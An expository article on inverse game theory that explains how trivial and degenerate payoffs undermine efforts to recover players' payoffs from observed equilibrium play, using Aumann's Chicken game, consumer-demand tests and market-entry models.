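# Trivial and degenerate payoffs in inverse equilibrium problems

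## Why constant payoffs make any joint play an equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Usually a theorist starts with what each player wants and works out how the players will act. In an inverse equilibrium problem, the analyst starts with the observed behavior of several players and looks for payoffs that would make it an equilibrium. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much each player values each outcome, and an equilibrium is a pattern of behavior that no player has reason to leave on its own.

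*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) gives several reasons for wanting such payoffs. An experimenter can check whether a model of the players allows any payoffs that fit the data. A forecaster can use payoffs recovered from past play to predict later play, and a firm that runs a market can adapt its rules to what its users turn out to value.

All methods that infer payoffs from observed play face the same problem. A player who values every outcome equally has no reason to deviate from any pattern of play, so payoffs of zero everywhere fit every data set. Many less obvious payoffs do too. To get a useful answer, an analyst has to choose among these payoffs using a rule that doesn't come from the data.

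### Joint play and equilibrium

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can Yield or Dare. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives the game the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff, and the second is the column driver's.

| | Column driver yields | Column driver dares |
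|---|---|---|
| Row driver yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row driver dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Joint play is the probability of each combination of actions. In Aumann's example, both drivers yield one third of the time, only the column driver dares one third of the time, and only the row driver dares the remaining third. Each driver therefore dares one third of the time, and if they decided independently, they would both dare and crash in one encounter out of nine. They never do, so something must coordinate their actions. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018), in *Computational Rationalization*, suggest thinking of a traffic light, which picks a combination and shows each player only their own part.

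In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others, and players who randomize do so independently. A correlated equilibrium allows for the traffic light. It is joint play in which no player, knowing only its own recommended action, expects to gain by taking another. To write this down for one player, let $a$ be its own action, $s$ the combination of actions the others take, $p(a,s)$ the joint play and $u(a,s)$ the player's payoff. Then for every action $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

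$$\sum_s p(a,s)\,u(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_s p(a,s)\,u(a',s).$$

The left side adds up what the player gets by following the recommendation $a$. The right side adds up what the player would get on the same occasions by taking $a'$ instead, with the others' actions unchanged. Each player has its own list of these inequalities. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which $p$ is a product of independent probabilities, one for each player.

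Aumann's joint play is an equilibrium because neither driver gains by ignoring a signal. When a driver sees the signal for Yield, the other driver is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding brings (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring brings (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A driver who sees the signal for Dare knows that the other will yield, so daring brings 7 and yielding brings 6. Each driver averages 5, and Aumann points out that no mixture of Nash equilibria gives both of them that much.

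An outside analyst also has a reason to prefer correlated equilibrium. Aumann proves that if the players start from the same probabilities over states of the world, and each always maximizes its expected payoff given what it knows, their joint play must be a correlated equilibrium. The analyst does not need to know what signals the players saw. Assuming a Nash equilibrium adds the assumption that the players chose independently, and in the Chicken data they plainly did not.

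### Any joint play passes

In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the observed joint play $p$ and must find the payoffs $u$. The consistent set contains all payoffs under which $p$ is an equilibrium. Each player's inequalities contain only that player's payoffs, so the analyst can consider each player separately.

If a player's own action never changes its payoff, the payoff depends at most on what the others do, so we can write it as $u(a,s) = t(s)$. Both sides of the inequality then equal $\sum_s p(a,s)\,t(s)$, because replacing $a$ by $a'$ inside $u$ changes nothing. The inequality therefore holds for every pair of actions, whatever $p$ is. If every player has payoffs of this kind, any joint play is an equilibrium, including one in which the two drivers crash every day.

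A player's payoffs are trivial if the player's own action never changes them. In a constant table, $t(s)$ is the same number for every $s$, and in the zero table that number is zero. Most papers in the field mention one of these two. Kuleshov and Schrijvers note that zero always satisfies the inequality, and Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett (2016), in *Efficiently Characterizing Games Consistent with Perturbed Equilibrium Observations*, make the point with a game whose payoffs are all the same constant. Waugh and colleagues credit Ng and Russell (2000) with the single-agent version, that a reward of zero makes all behavior look rational. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) still opens with the zero matrix, and responds by estimating the whole consistent set for two-player Nash play without selecting anything from it.

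With real data, the trivial payoffs have a further advantage over the true ones, because sampling error cannot make them fail the equilibrium test. Suppose an analyst sees only ten encounters from the Chicken example: five in which both drivers yield, two in which only the column driver dares, and three in which only the row driver dares. Such a sample is not unusual when the three outcomes are equally likely. The row driver yields in seven of these encounters, and the column driver also yields in five of those seven. With Aumann's payoffs, yielding earned the row driver 5 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 34 over the seven encounters, whereas daring would have earned 5 × 7 + 2 × 0 = 35. The true payoffs therefore narrowly fail the test on this sample, while the zero table passes on any sample.

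### The shape of the consistent set

The inequality is linear in the payoffs, and this fixes the shape of the consistent set. If two payoff tables $u$ and $v$ both satisfy it, adding the two inequalities shows that $u + v$ satisfies it as well. If $u$ satisfies it, so does $u$ multiplied by any positive number. A set with these two properties is a convex cone. Trivial payoffs contribute equally to both sides, so the analyst can add any trivial payoffs to a consistent table and the result stays consistent. (Multiplying by a negative number is another matter. It reverses every preference, and the reversed table usually fails.)

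Non-trivial payoffs can be arbitrarily close to the zero table. Dividing Aumann's payoffs by a million leaves them consistent and, strictly speaking, non-trivial. Telling an algorithm only to avoid trivial payoffs therefore constrains it very little. If it looks for the smallest payoffs compatible with the data, it will keep shrinking its answer towards zero unless another rule prevents this.

If a player has $m$ actions and the other players have $M$ combinations of actions, the player's payoff table has $mM$ entries. A trivial table is determined by one freely chosen number for each combination of the others' actions, so the trivial tables form a space of $M$ dimensions. The constant tables form a one-dimensional space within it, and the zero table is a single point. With two players and ten actions each, a player's table has 100 entries, the trivial tables have 10 dimensions, and the constant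 tables have 1.

In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) prove the general version of this count and call the trivial part of a game its nonstrategic component. They start from the fact that the usual equilibrium concepts depend only on the payoff differences a player can bring about by changing its own action. In one of their examples, a two-player coordination game, they raise the row player's payoff by 1 whenever the column player picks one particular action, and the equilibria don't change. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) separates out the same component before studying how players learn.

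Excluding the zero payoff, excluding constant payoffs and excluding all trivial payoffs are thus three different tasks. A rule against the zero table still allows a driver who receives 5 whatever happens. A rule that also forbids constants still allows a driver who receives 5 when the other yields and 1 when the other dares. This driver may care a great deal about the outcome, but is indifferent between yielding and daring, and so has no reason to deviate from any signal. These payoffs therefore explain the data no better than the zero table does.

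Removing the trivial part of an answer does not exclude trivial payoffs as an answer. Analysts remove the trivial part with a normalization, an equation they impose on payoffs to remove freedom the data leave open. Candogan and colleagues require that, for each combination of the others' actions, a player's payoffs sum to zero over its own actions. Every game then has exactly one normalized version with the same payoff differences. This removes all $M$ trivial dimensions, but the zero table still satisfies the equation and is the normalized version of every trivial game.

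Candogan and colleagues show that the trivial part of the payoffs has no influence on where the equilibria lie but a large one on how good they are for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma that Aumann prints, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while its partner gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The normalization subtracts 4 from a player's payoff when the other cooperates and 0.5 when the other defects. Mutual cooperation now gives each player −2 and mutual defection gives each 0.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged but defecting together is now better for both. An analyst who watches two people defect every time cannot tell which of the two games they are playing. Anyone who wants recovered payoffs in order to judge how well off people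 are should find this more worrying than the zero table, because the zero table is easier to recognize as wrong.

### The Chicken example

The payoff table and the joint play are Aumann's. The calculations on them from here on are not.

Suppose an analyst knows the joint play, one third on each of the three combinations without a crash, and does not know the payoffs. Call the row driver's payoffs $a$ (both yield), $b$ (it yields and the other dares), $c$ (it dares and the other yields) and $d$ (both dare). Only two differences matter:

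$$x = a - c, \qquad y = b - d.$$

Here $x$ is the driver's gain from Yield over Dare when the other driver yields, and $y$ is the same gain when the other dares. A driver who sees the signal for Yield faces a yielding and a daring opponent equally often, so the inequality is $\tfrac13 x + \tfrac13 y \ge 0$. A driver who sees the signal for Dare always faces a yielding opponent, so the inequality is $-\tfrac13 x \ge 0$. The consistent set is therefore

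$$x \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad x + y \ge 0.$$

The two conditions define a wedge in the $(x, y)$ plane, and the trivial payoffs are at its tip, where $x = y = 0$. Aumann's payoffs of 6, 2, 7 and 0 give $x = -1$ and $y = 2$, a point well inside the wedge. By symmetry, the column driver faces the same two conditions.

Degenerate payoffs are not trivial, but they leave the player indifferent in some situation where it was seen to choose. Here they lie on the edges of the wedge. On the edge $x = 0$, a driver who sees the signal for Dare would do equally well by yielding, and on the edge $x + y = 0$, one who sees the signal for Yield would do equally well by daring. Such payoffs explain only one of the driver's two choices.

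Forbidding degenerate payoffs along with trivial ones works for these data, but with other data it can exclude the true payoffs. Suppose that the drivers had no traffic light and each yielded independently with probability 2/3, which is the Nash equilibrium of Aumann's table in which both drivers randomize. A driver who randomizes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the two actions, or they would always take the better one. The two inequalities then reduce to the equation $y = -2x$, and every non-trivial solution is degenerate, including the true payoffs. The equation holds for $x = -1$ and $y = 2$, but also for $x = 1$ and $y = -2$, which describes drivers with the opposite preferences, who want to do whatever the other one does. Independent play cannot rule out these preferences, as the coordinated play in the Chicken example does.

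To compare payoffs recovered under different rules it helps to have a single number that depends on them. A natural one is what they imply for a morning when the traffic light is broken. Give both drivers the recovered payoffs, let them choose independently, and let $q$ be the probability that each yields in the symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium. Each driver must be indifferent between its two actions, so

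$$q\,x + (1-q)\,y = 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{y}{y-x}.$$

This is the independent-play prediction, which is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 for the true payoffs. The drivers in the data also yield two thirds of the time, but this is a coincidence. If $b$ rises from 2 to 3, the same joint play is still an equilibrium, but the prediction becomes 3/4.

| Row driver's payoffs $a, b, c, d$ | $x$ | $y$ | Kind | Independent-play prediction |
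|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 7, 0 (true) | −1 | 2 | neither trivial nor degenerate | 2/3 |
| 6, 2, 7, 1 | −1 | 1 | degenerate | 1/2 |
| 6, 2, 7, −1,000 | −1 | 1,002 | neither trivial nor degenerate | 0.999 |
| 7, 2, 7, 0 | 0 | 2 | degenerate | 1 |
| 5, 1, 5, 1 | 0 | 0 | trivial | anything from 0 to 1 |

All five tables are consistent with the data. Over the whole consistent set, excluding trivial payoffs, the prediction can take any value from 1/2 to 1. This is because $y$ must be positive, the two conditions confine $r = -x/y$ to the range from 0 to 1, and $q = 1/(1+r)$. The two ends of the range belong to the degenerate edges. With trivial payoffs the formula gives 0/0, every $q$ satisfies the indifference condition, and the prediction can be anything from 0 to 1. So an analyst who fails to exclude trivial payoffs learns nothing from the data about the broken traffic light, and excluding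 them only halves the range. The range remains wide because the drivers never crashed, so the data limit how attractive a crash could be but not how terrible, as the third row of the table shows.

The prediction depends only on the ratio of $x$ to $y$, so multiplying the payoffs by a positive number or adding trivial payoffs does not change it. We can use it to compare two rules by the incentives they recover, but not to assess welfare.

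### Constant utility in consumer theory

Economists met the same difficulty earlier, with a single shopper rather than several players. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) showed how to test whether purchase data are consistent with utility maximization, and how to recover the underlying preferences, without assuming a formula for utility. He built on results Sydney Afriat published in the 1960s. A utility function explains a set of purchases if each bundle the shopper bought was at least as good as every other bundle they could have afforded at the time. A constant utility function meets this condition for any set of purchases.

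Afriat and Varian therefore ask for a utility that is never satiated: close to every bundle there is another that the shopper likes better. This requirement rules out some choices. Suppose that on Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 5 on one apple and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends 5 on two apples and one pear. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 4 on Monday. If it were at least as good as Monday's, the shopper could have used the leftover money to buy something better than either, so Monday's bundle must be strictly better. Tuesday's prices likewise imply that Tuesday's bundle is strictly better. A constant utility explains both choices, but no utility that is never satiated can.

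In Afriat's version the test is a list of inequalities. Let $z_t$ be the bundle the shopper bought on occasion $t$ and $\pi_t$ the prices it faced. The analyst looks for utility levels $U_t$ and numbers $\lambda_t$, the value to the shopper of one more unit of money, such that for every two occasions $s$ and $t$

$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\,\pi_t\cdot(z_s - z_t).$$

If every $\lambda_t$ is zero and every $U_t$ is the same number, any purchases satisfy the inequalities. This is the constant utility again, and requiring every $\lambda_t$ to be positive rules it out. For the shopper above, the two inequalities are $U_2 \le U_1 - \lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - \lambda_2$, which cannot both hold when $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive.

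Kuleshov and Schrijvers say they took the idea of describing preferences by linear inequalities from this literature. The condition against satiation is harder to apply to games. It works for shopping because bundles have prices and quantities, so a shopper with money left over can always buy something they like better, and few people would dispute that assumption about shoppers. A driver's choices, Yield and Dare, have neither prices nor quantities. An analyst who wants to rule out indifference in a game must therefore state explicitly which payoffs may not be equal, or by how much they must differ, and defend that choice on grounds other than the observed play.

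## Fixing the sum of the payoffs: Kuleshov and Schrijvers

Kuleshov and Schrijvers describe each player's payoffs by a short list of numbers and require the list to sum to 1. This rule allows any two payoffs to be equal and adds only one linear equation per player. Researchers still use versions of it. It excludes the zero table, but in many games it allows a constant table, which also gives the player no incentives.

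### Payoffs as sums of outcome values

The paper deals with games that have too many players for a full payoff table to be practical. Twenty players with two actions each have $2^{20}$ combinations of actions, more than a million, and every player has a payoff for each. Most games that people study have more structure. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network, so a player with two actions and three neighbours, who also have two actions each, has only $2^4 = 16$ payoffs to specify. In a congestion game, the players choose sets of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the delay on each road depends on how many players use it.

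Kuleshov and Schrijvers treat all these games in the same way. Each player has a list of $d$ possible outcomes, and each combination of actions triggers some of them. The player's payoff is the sum of the values of the outcomes triggered. In a graphical game an outcome is one combination of actions by the player and its neighbours, and exactly one occurs at a time. In a congestion game an outcome is a road together with a number of users, and a player triggers one for every road on its route. If $v_o$ is the value of outcome $o$ and $O(a,s)$ is the set of outcomes triggered when the player takes $a$ and the others take $s$, then

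$$u(a,s) = \sum_{o \in O(a,s)} v_o .$$

Putting this into the equilibrium inequality and collecting the terms for each outcome gives

$$\sum_o c_o v_o \ge 0, \qquad c_o = \sum_{s:\, o \in O(a,s)} p(a,s) \;-\; \sum_{s:\, o \in O(a',s)} p(a,s).$$

The first sum in $c_o$ is the probability that the player follows the recommendation $a$ and outcome $o$ occurs. The second is the probability that the player receives the recommendation $a$ and $o$ would have occurred if it had taken $a'$ instead. There is one vector $c$ for each pair of actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that a computer can calculate these vectors efficiently for most of the structured games in the literature, provided the joint play is a mixture of a modest number of independent plays. The analyst then solves

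$$\min_{v_1,\dots,v_n} \sum_i f(v_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c \cdot v_i \ge 0 \text{ for every pair of actions}, \qquad \sum_k v_{ik} = 1 \text{ for every player } i.$$

The analyst is free to choose the function $f$, which selects one answer from the many that satisfy the constraints. If $f = 0$, any of these answers is acceptable.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers call the last equation a non-degeneracy condition, but it is a normalization, since it still allows a player to be indifferent. It excludes $v = 0$ and fixes the scale of $v$. If a vector in the consistent cone has a positive sum, the equation keeps only one of its positive multiples.

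The same equation appears in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, by Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026). They look for the parameters that minimize what the players could have gained, in total, by deviating from the observed play. Halving the parameters halves this total, so without a normalization the best parameters would always be zero. Feik et al. suggest requiring the parameters to be non-negative and to sum to 1, and warn in a footnote that this removes only the ambiguity of scale.

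### Constant values in graphical games

In a graphical game, each combination of actions triggers exactly one outcome, so a player that values all outcomes equally gets the same payoff whatever the players do. The entries of each $c$ therefore sum to zero, and Kuleshov and Schrijvers point out that a constant $v$ is a valid solution. The same is true of polymatrix games, in which a player plays a separate two-player game against each of the others, because every combination of actions triggers the same number of outcomes.

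In these games, the equation excludes the zero vector but still allows an equally trivial one. The vector whose entries are all $1/d$ satisfies the equation because its entries sum to 1.

Fixing the sum also leaves the size of the incentives undetermined. In the Chicken example, each driver has four outcomes, one for each combination of actions, with values $v = (a, b, c, d)$. Aumann's payoffs are 6, 2, 7 and 0, with a mean of 3.75. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by any small positive number $\varepsilon$, and adding 1/4 to each entry gives payoffs that sum to 1 and are consistent with the data, with $x = -\varepsilon$ and $y = 2\varepsilon$. The equation holds even if $\varepsilon$ is a millionth.

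To avoid constant solutions, Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest adding the constraint $v \ge 0$ and choosing $f(v) = \sum_o v_o \log v_o$ to maximize entropy. The constraint is harmless, because the analyst can always add a constant and rescale, but this choice of $f$ makes the program return constant payoffs for every graphical game, whatever the players did. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over its parts. For non-negative vectors that sum to 1, its maximum is $\log d$, reached only by the constant vector with $1/d$ in every entry. That vector satisfies all the equilibrium constraints because each $c$ sums to zero. For the Chicken example, the program returns 1/4 in every cell.

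Kuleshov and Schrijvers first published the paper in a 2015 conference volume, and their own version is dated February 2016. In that version the formula matches the text, since minimizing $\sum_o v_o \log v_o$ is the same as maximizing entropy, so a misprinted sign does not explain the problem. Reversing the sign would not fix the method either. In the Chicken example, the consistent non-negative vector with the least entropy puts all the value on yielding to a driver who dares, which gives $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, a point on one of the degenerate edges. The program would also no longer be convex, so it would lose its guarantee of an efficient solution.

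Two other common choices of $f$ also fail to exclude the constant vector. The Euclidean norm of a vector with sum 1 is smallest when all entries are equal, so minimizing it returns the constant vector. The paper suggests the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, for getting a $v$ with few non-zero entries. But every non-negative vector that sums to 1 has an L1 norm of 1, the minimum for that sum. The constant vector therefore ties with all the other non-negative solutions, and the answer depends on where the software stops.

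| Choice of $f$ for the Chicken example | $a, b, c, d$ | $x$ | $y$ | Independent-play prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest entropy, $v \ge 0$ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Smallest Euclidean norm | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Smallest L1 norm | any non-negative solution | varies | varies | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Least entropy, $v \ge 0$ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
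| True payoffs divided by 15 | 2/5, 2/15, 7/15, 0 | −1/15 | 2/15 | 2/3 |

More generally, any convex $f$ that treats all outcomes alike has this defect. Averaging all the reorderings of a vector that sums to 1 gives the constant vector, and by convexity $f$ is no larger there than at the original vector. To avoid the constant vector, the analyst has to give $f$ information about which outcomes differ. Kuleshov and Schrijvers say $f$ may include prior knowledge, but then it is the prior knowledge that excludes the constant vector.

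### A condition on incentives

Later in the paper, Kuleshov and Schrijvers use a second condition, which they call non-indifference. It requires that in at least one situation, the player can change their payoff by changing their own action. This excludes exactly the trivial payoffs.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers need the non-indifference condition to prove that the inverse problem is NP-hard, and so unlikely to have an efficient solution, when the analyst doesn't know which players are neighbours. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of games. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that at least one of the three parts of every clause is true. Each clause becomes a game, and each variable becomes a player who picks True or False. In each game the analyst must link one of the clause's three players to an extra player. The observed play forces the players to be indifferent when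 they are not linked, so the non-indifference condition forces them to have a preference when they are. A player therefore cannot be linked both in a game where it picks True and in one where it picks False, and finding suitable links amounts to solving the puzzle. With only the sum condition, the problem would not be hard, because constant values would fit any links the analyst chose.

Non-indifference still permits degenerate payoffs and incentives as small as a millionth. In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) make a stricter assumption for games like Chicken, that every payoff difference a player can cause by changing its own action is non-zero. For the row driver this means $x \neq 0$ and $y \neq 0$, which excludes the trivial payoffs and the degenerate edge $x = 0$, but not the other edge, $x + y = 0$. One of their estimators uses the ratio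 of $|x|$ to $|y|$, so small incentives are not a problem, but for trivial payoffs the ratio would be 0/0.

### The sign of the values

Requiring a positive sum loses no generality in a graphical game, because adding a constant to $v$ doesn't change any incentive. The sign of the sum does matter in a congestion game, because adding 1 to the value of every road makes routes with more roads more attractive.

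Suppose a lone traveller can get to work by road R or by roads S and T. The traveller values R at −5 and S and T at −1 each, and so takes S and T. The only equilibrium constraint is $v_S + v_T \ge v_R$. The true values satisfy it, but they sum to −7, and no positive multiple of them sums to 1. The program can return only vectors with $v_R = 1 - (v_S + v_T)$, and the constraint then gives

$$v_S + v_T \ge \tfrac12 .$$

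The traveller appears to like the roads it took. Under the maximum-entropy rule, each road is worth 1/3, so the chosen route is worth 2/3 and the other route is worth 1/3. These payoffs are not trivial, but they attribute the choice to the chosen route having more roads, and they predict that the traveller would take a detour over three such roads if one were available.

This objection does not apply to every use of the program. In Kuleshov and Schrijvers's congestion games, the value of an outcome is the delay on the road, a cost to the player. Delays are never negative, so requiring them to sum to 1 only fixes the unit of time. But players want less delay, so the equilibrium constraint has to be $c \cdot v \le 0$. The 2016 version prints $\le$ where it introduces the constraint and $\ge$ in the program itself. With delays and $\ge$, the player's route would have to be at least as slow as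 the alternative. An analyst can recover delays by using $\le$, or recover negative payoffs by requiring a sum of −1. The objection does apply when the program is used as printed and the payoffs are mostly costs.

Even with the sign right, maximizing entropy is still a bad way to choose a vector. The true delays become 5/7 for R and 1/7 each for S and T, which satisfy $v_S + v_T \le v_R$. The constant vector violates this constraint, so the program returns the most even vector that satisfies it, which is 1/2 for R and 1/4 each for S and T. Both routes then have a delay of 1/2, so the traveller is indifferent between them. The payoffs are trivial again, even though the road values differ. Minimizing the Euclidean norm gives the same answer.

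Feik and colleagues handle costs more simply. In their test case, 20 firms sell in 7 markets, and production costs enter each firm's profit with a minus sign, so the cost parameters are never negative. This works whenever the analyst knows in advance which items the players like and which they dislike.

### Pooling several games

Kuleshov and Schrijvers let the analyst observe several games in which the players have the same values, for instance when drivers use a road network where some roads close on certain days. They combine the constraints from all the games into one program. Each new game can shrink the consistent set, but a constant vector that satisfies each game's constraints also satisfies the combined program. *Efficiently Characterizing Games Consistent with Perturbed Equilibrium Observations* gives an example in which the analyst sees play from several slightly different versions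 of one game and looks for the explanation that needs the smallest differences between versions. The all-constant game needs no differences, so it explains the play perfectly. In his thesis version of that paper, Ziani restricts payoffs to between 0 and 1 and finds that the all-constant game is still optimal.

Pooling can still reveal a lot about the non-trivial payoffs. Suppose the two drivers from the Chicken example also meet at a second crossing, with no traffic light, where each yields independently with probability 2/3. The first crossing gives $x \le 0$ and $x + y \ge 0$, and the second gives $y = -2x$. Together these leave a half-line from $x = y = 0$ through the true payoffs. Every point on it except $x = y = 0$ gives a prediction of 2/3 under independent play. Among non-trivial payoffs, the data therefore determine everything about the drivers' incentives except their scale, but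 the greatest-entropy program still returns 1/4 in every cell.

Pooling the traveller's choices turns the wrong sign into a wrong conclusion about whether any values explain them. Suppose that on Tuesday the traveller can use S alone or both S and T, and takes S alone. On Wednesday it can use T alone or both, and takes T alone. The first choice gives $v_T \le 0$ and the second gives $v_S \le 0$. The journey to work gives $v_R \le v_S + v_T$, so no road can have a positive value, and the values cannot sum to 1. The program therefore reports that no values explain the traveller's choices, although values of −5, −1 and −1 for R, S and T explain all three. An experimenter who used the program to check a model of the players, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers propose, would reject a correct model.

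## Setting one action's payoff to zero: models of market entry

Economists who study market entry face the inverse problem. They see which companies opened a hotel in a town or bid for a road contract, and they want to find the profits that would explain those decisions. They usually assume that a firm that stays out earns zero, and that a firm that enters earns a profit that includes a random shock. The analyst doesn't know the shock but fixes its spread in advance. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, lists the fixed spread, usually a variance of one, among the standard normalizations in econometrics.

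Setting a firm's payoff from staying out of the market to zero still leaves trivial payoffs in the consistent set and discards information about how well off the players are, although zero seems a natural value. Whether this matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict.

### The Chicken example as an entry game

Let Yield stand for staying out of a market and Dare for entering it. Setting the two payoffs for Yield to zero ($a = b = 0$) leaves $c$, what a lone entrant earns, and $d$, what a firm earns when its rival enters too. Since $x = -c$ and $y = -d$, the two equilibrium conditions become

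$$c \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d \le -c.$$

A lone entrant does not lose money, and a firm that meets a rival loses at least as much as a lone entrant gains. The true payoffs become $c = 1$ and $d = -2$, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

Like the normalization that Candogan and colleagues use, the convention removes every trivial dimension from a payoff table but still allows the zero table. Here $c = d = 0$ satisfies both conditions.

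The shock makes this answer testable. Suppose a firm's profit from entering is $c$ or $d$ plus a shock, drawn independently for each firm from a standard normal distribution. Both firms see both shocks and play a pure Nash equilibrium. If $c = d = 0$, each firm enters whenever its shock is positive, so each of the four combinations of entry decisions should occur a quarter of the time. In the Chicken data the two firms never both enter, which counts against $c = d = 0$.

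Fixing the spread of the shocks also fixes the scale of the payoffs. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a shock falls below $z$. With $d$ below $c$, both firms stay out when neither would profit even alone, which has probability $\Phi(-c)^2$, and both enter when both would profit despite the rival, which has probability $\Phi(d)^2$. Suppose both stay out in a third of encounters and both enter in 1 out of 25. Then $c$ is about −0.20 and $d$ about −0.84, measured in standard deviations of the shock. Multiplying both numbers by ten would raise the predicted share of encounters with no entry from 33% to 95%, so the rescaled payoffs would no longer fit the observed frequencies.

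For the actual Chicken data, in which nobody crashes, $c$ is again −0.20 but $d$ runs off to minus infinity, because any finite $d$ predicts an occasional crash. A lone entrant now loses money on average, although the conditions without shocks require $c \ge 0$. The model has no traffic light, so it attributes every decision to dare to an unusually good shock. Remove the shocks and neither driver would ever dare, which makes the independent-play prediction 1 instead of the true 2/3. The fixed spread has excluded the trivial answer, but at the price of an assumption about where the variation in behavior comes from. (Models with logit choice rely on a similar assumption.)

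### Welfare comparisons

The payoffs of Aumann's two drivers add up to 12 when both yield and to 9 when one dares and the other yields. After the analyst sets the payoff from Yield to zero, those totals become 0 and 1, so the ranking reverses.

The reason is that the convention subtracts a different number depending on what the other driver does. A driver who yields really gets 6 if the other yields and 2 if the other dares. The convention turns both into zero, and with them the 4 units by which this driver prefers a considerate opponent. Those 4 units belong to the trivial part of the payoffs, so the equilibrium conditions contain no information about them. Choosing a different zero gives a different ranking again:

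| Version of the Chicken payoffs | Total if both yield | Total if one dares | Total if both dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Yield set to zero | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Dare set to zero | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average over own actions set to zero | −1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Both drivers share the same payoff | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Every row has $x = -1$ and $y = 2$, so the predicted behavior is the same in each. When the payoff to Dare is set to zero, the drivers appear better off crashing than yielding to each other.

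The zero convention also reverses the ranking of mutual cooperation and mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma, as the normalization of Candogan and colleagues did in Aumann's version. If a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0, setting the payoff from cooperating to zero makes mutual cooperation worth 0 to each player and leaves mutual defection worth 1.

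The three normalized rows of the table belong to one family. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), which deals with single decision makers, fixes a weighted average of the payoffs over the available actions in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives the zero convention, and equal weights with an average of zero give the normalization that Candogan and colleagues use for games. The same description covers games if "state" means the combination of the other players' actions.

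Any such rule removes the part of the game that Candogan and colleagues call nonstrategic. They split the rest into a potential component, which behaves like a game in which all players share one payoff, and a harmonic component, which contains the conflict between the players' interests. A game with no harmonic component always has a pure Nash equilibrium, whereas a harmonic game generically has none.

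Chicken has no harmonic component. The last row of the table gives both drivers 1 if exactly one of them dares, 0 if both yield and −1 if both dare, and these shared payoffs produce exactly the incentives of Aumann's game. In Aumann's game, each driver would much rather dare while the other yields (a payoff of 7) than yield while the other dares (a payoff of 2). But neither driver can move between those two outcomes by changing only their own action, so this conflict lies entirely in the nonstrategic component. An analyst who sees only the drivers' behavior therefore cannot tell whether their interests conflict or they share the same payoffs.

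So it matters whether a firm really earns zero by staying out or the analyst has set that payoff to zero for convenience. If a firm has no other business in a town, it earns nothing there by staying out, whoever else enters. Its normalized profits are then its real profits, up to scale, and an analyst can add them across firms once they share a unit such as dollars. A chain that already owns a hotel across the road is different, because it loses guests if it stays out and a rival enters, just as a driver in Chicken loses if he swerves and the other driver goes straight.

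Some welfare comparisons remain correct even when the payoff set to zero is not truly zero. In the Chicken example, setting the payoff from Yield to zero changes a driver's average payoff by an amount that depends only on how often the other driver takes each action. The other driver yields two thirds of the time both with the traffic light and in the independent play that follows when it breaks, so both averages change by the same amount. A driver's true average is 5 with the light and 4⅔ without it, and the normalized averages are 1/3 and 0. The light therefore adds 1/3 per driver on either scale, but the percentage gain is about 7% with the true payoffs and undefined with the normalized ones. Gao warns against percentage changes in welfare for this reason, and compares them to percentage changes in temperature, which depend on whether the thermometer shows Celsius or Fahrenheit.

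### Predicting behavior in one-shot games

Before predicting anything, the analyst has to recover $c$ and $d$ separately, but the Chicken data only narrow them down to a wedge. *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) shows that richer data can recover both under weak assumptions about the form of the payoffs. The method uses variables that affect one player's payoff but not another's, such as each firm's distance from a building site, including extreme values of those variables. If a rival is so far away that it almost never enters, a firm's entry decisions reveal what it expects to earn alone, and if the rival is so close that it almost always enters, they reveal what the firm expects to earn against competition.

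Bajari and colleagues apply their model to contractors deciding whether to bid on highway projects in California. They find that the firms are more likely to play an equilibrium if it maximizes their joint profits, and if no other equilibrium is better for all of them. Both findings rely on comparing payoff levels across outcomes, which incentives alone do not determine. The findings are sound if a contractor that does not bid earns the same whoever else bids. This is plausible for a single road project, but less so if the winner becomes a stronger competitor for the next one.

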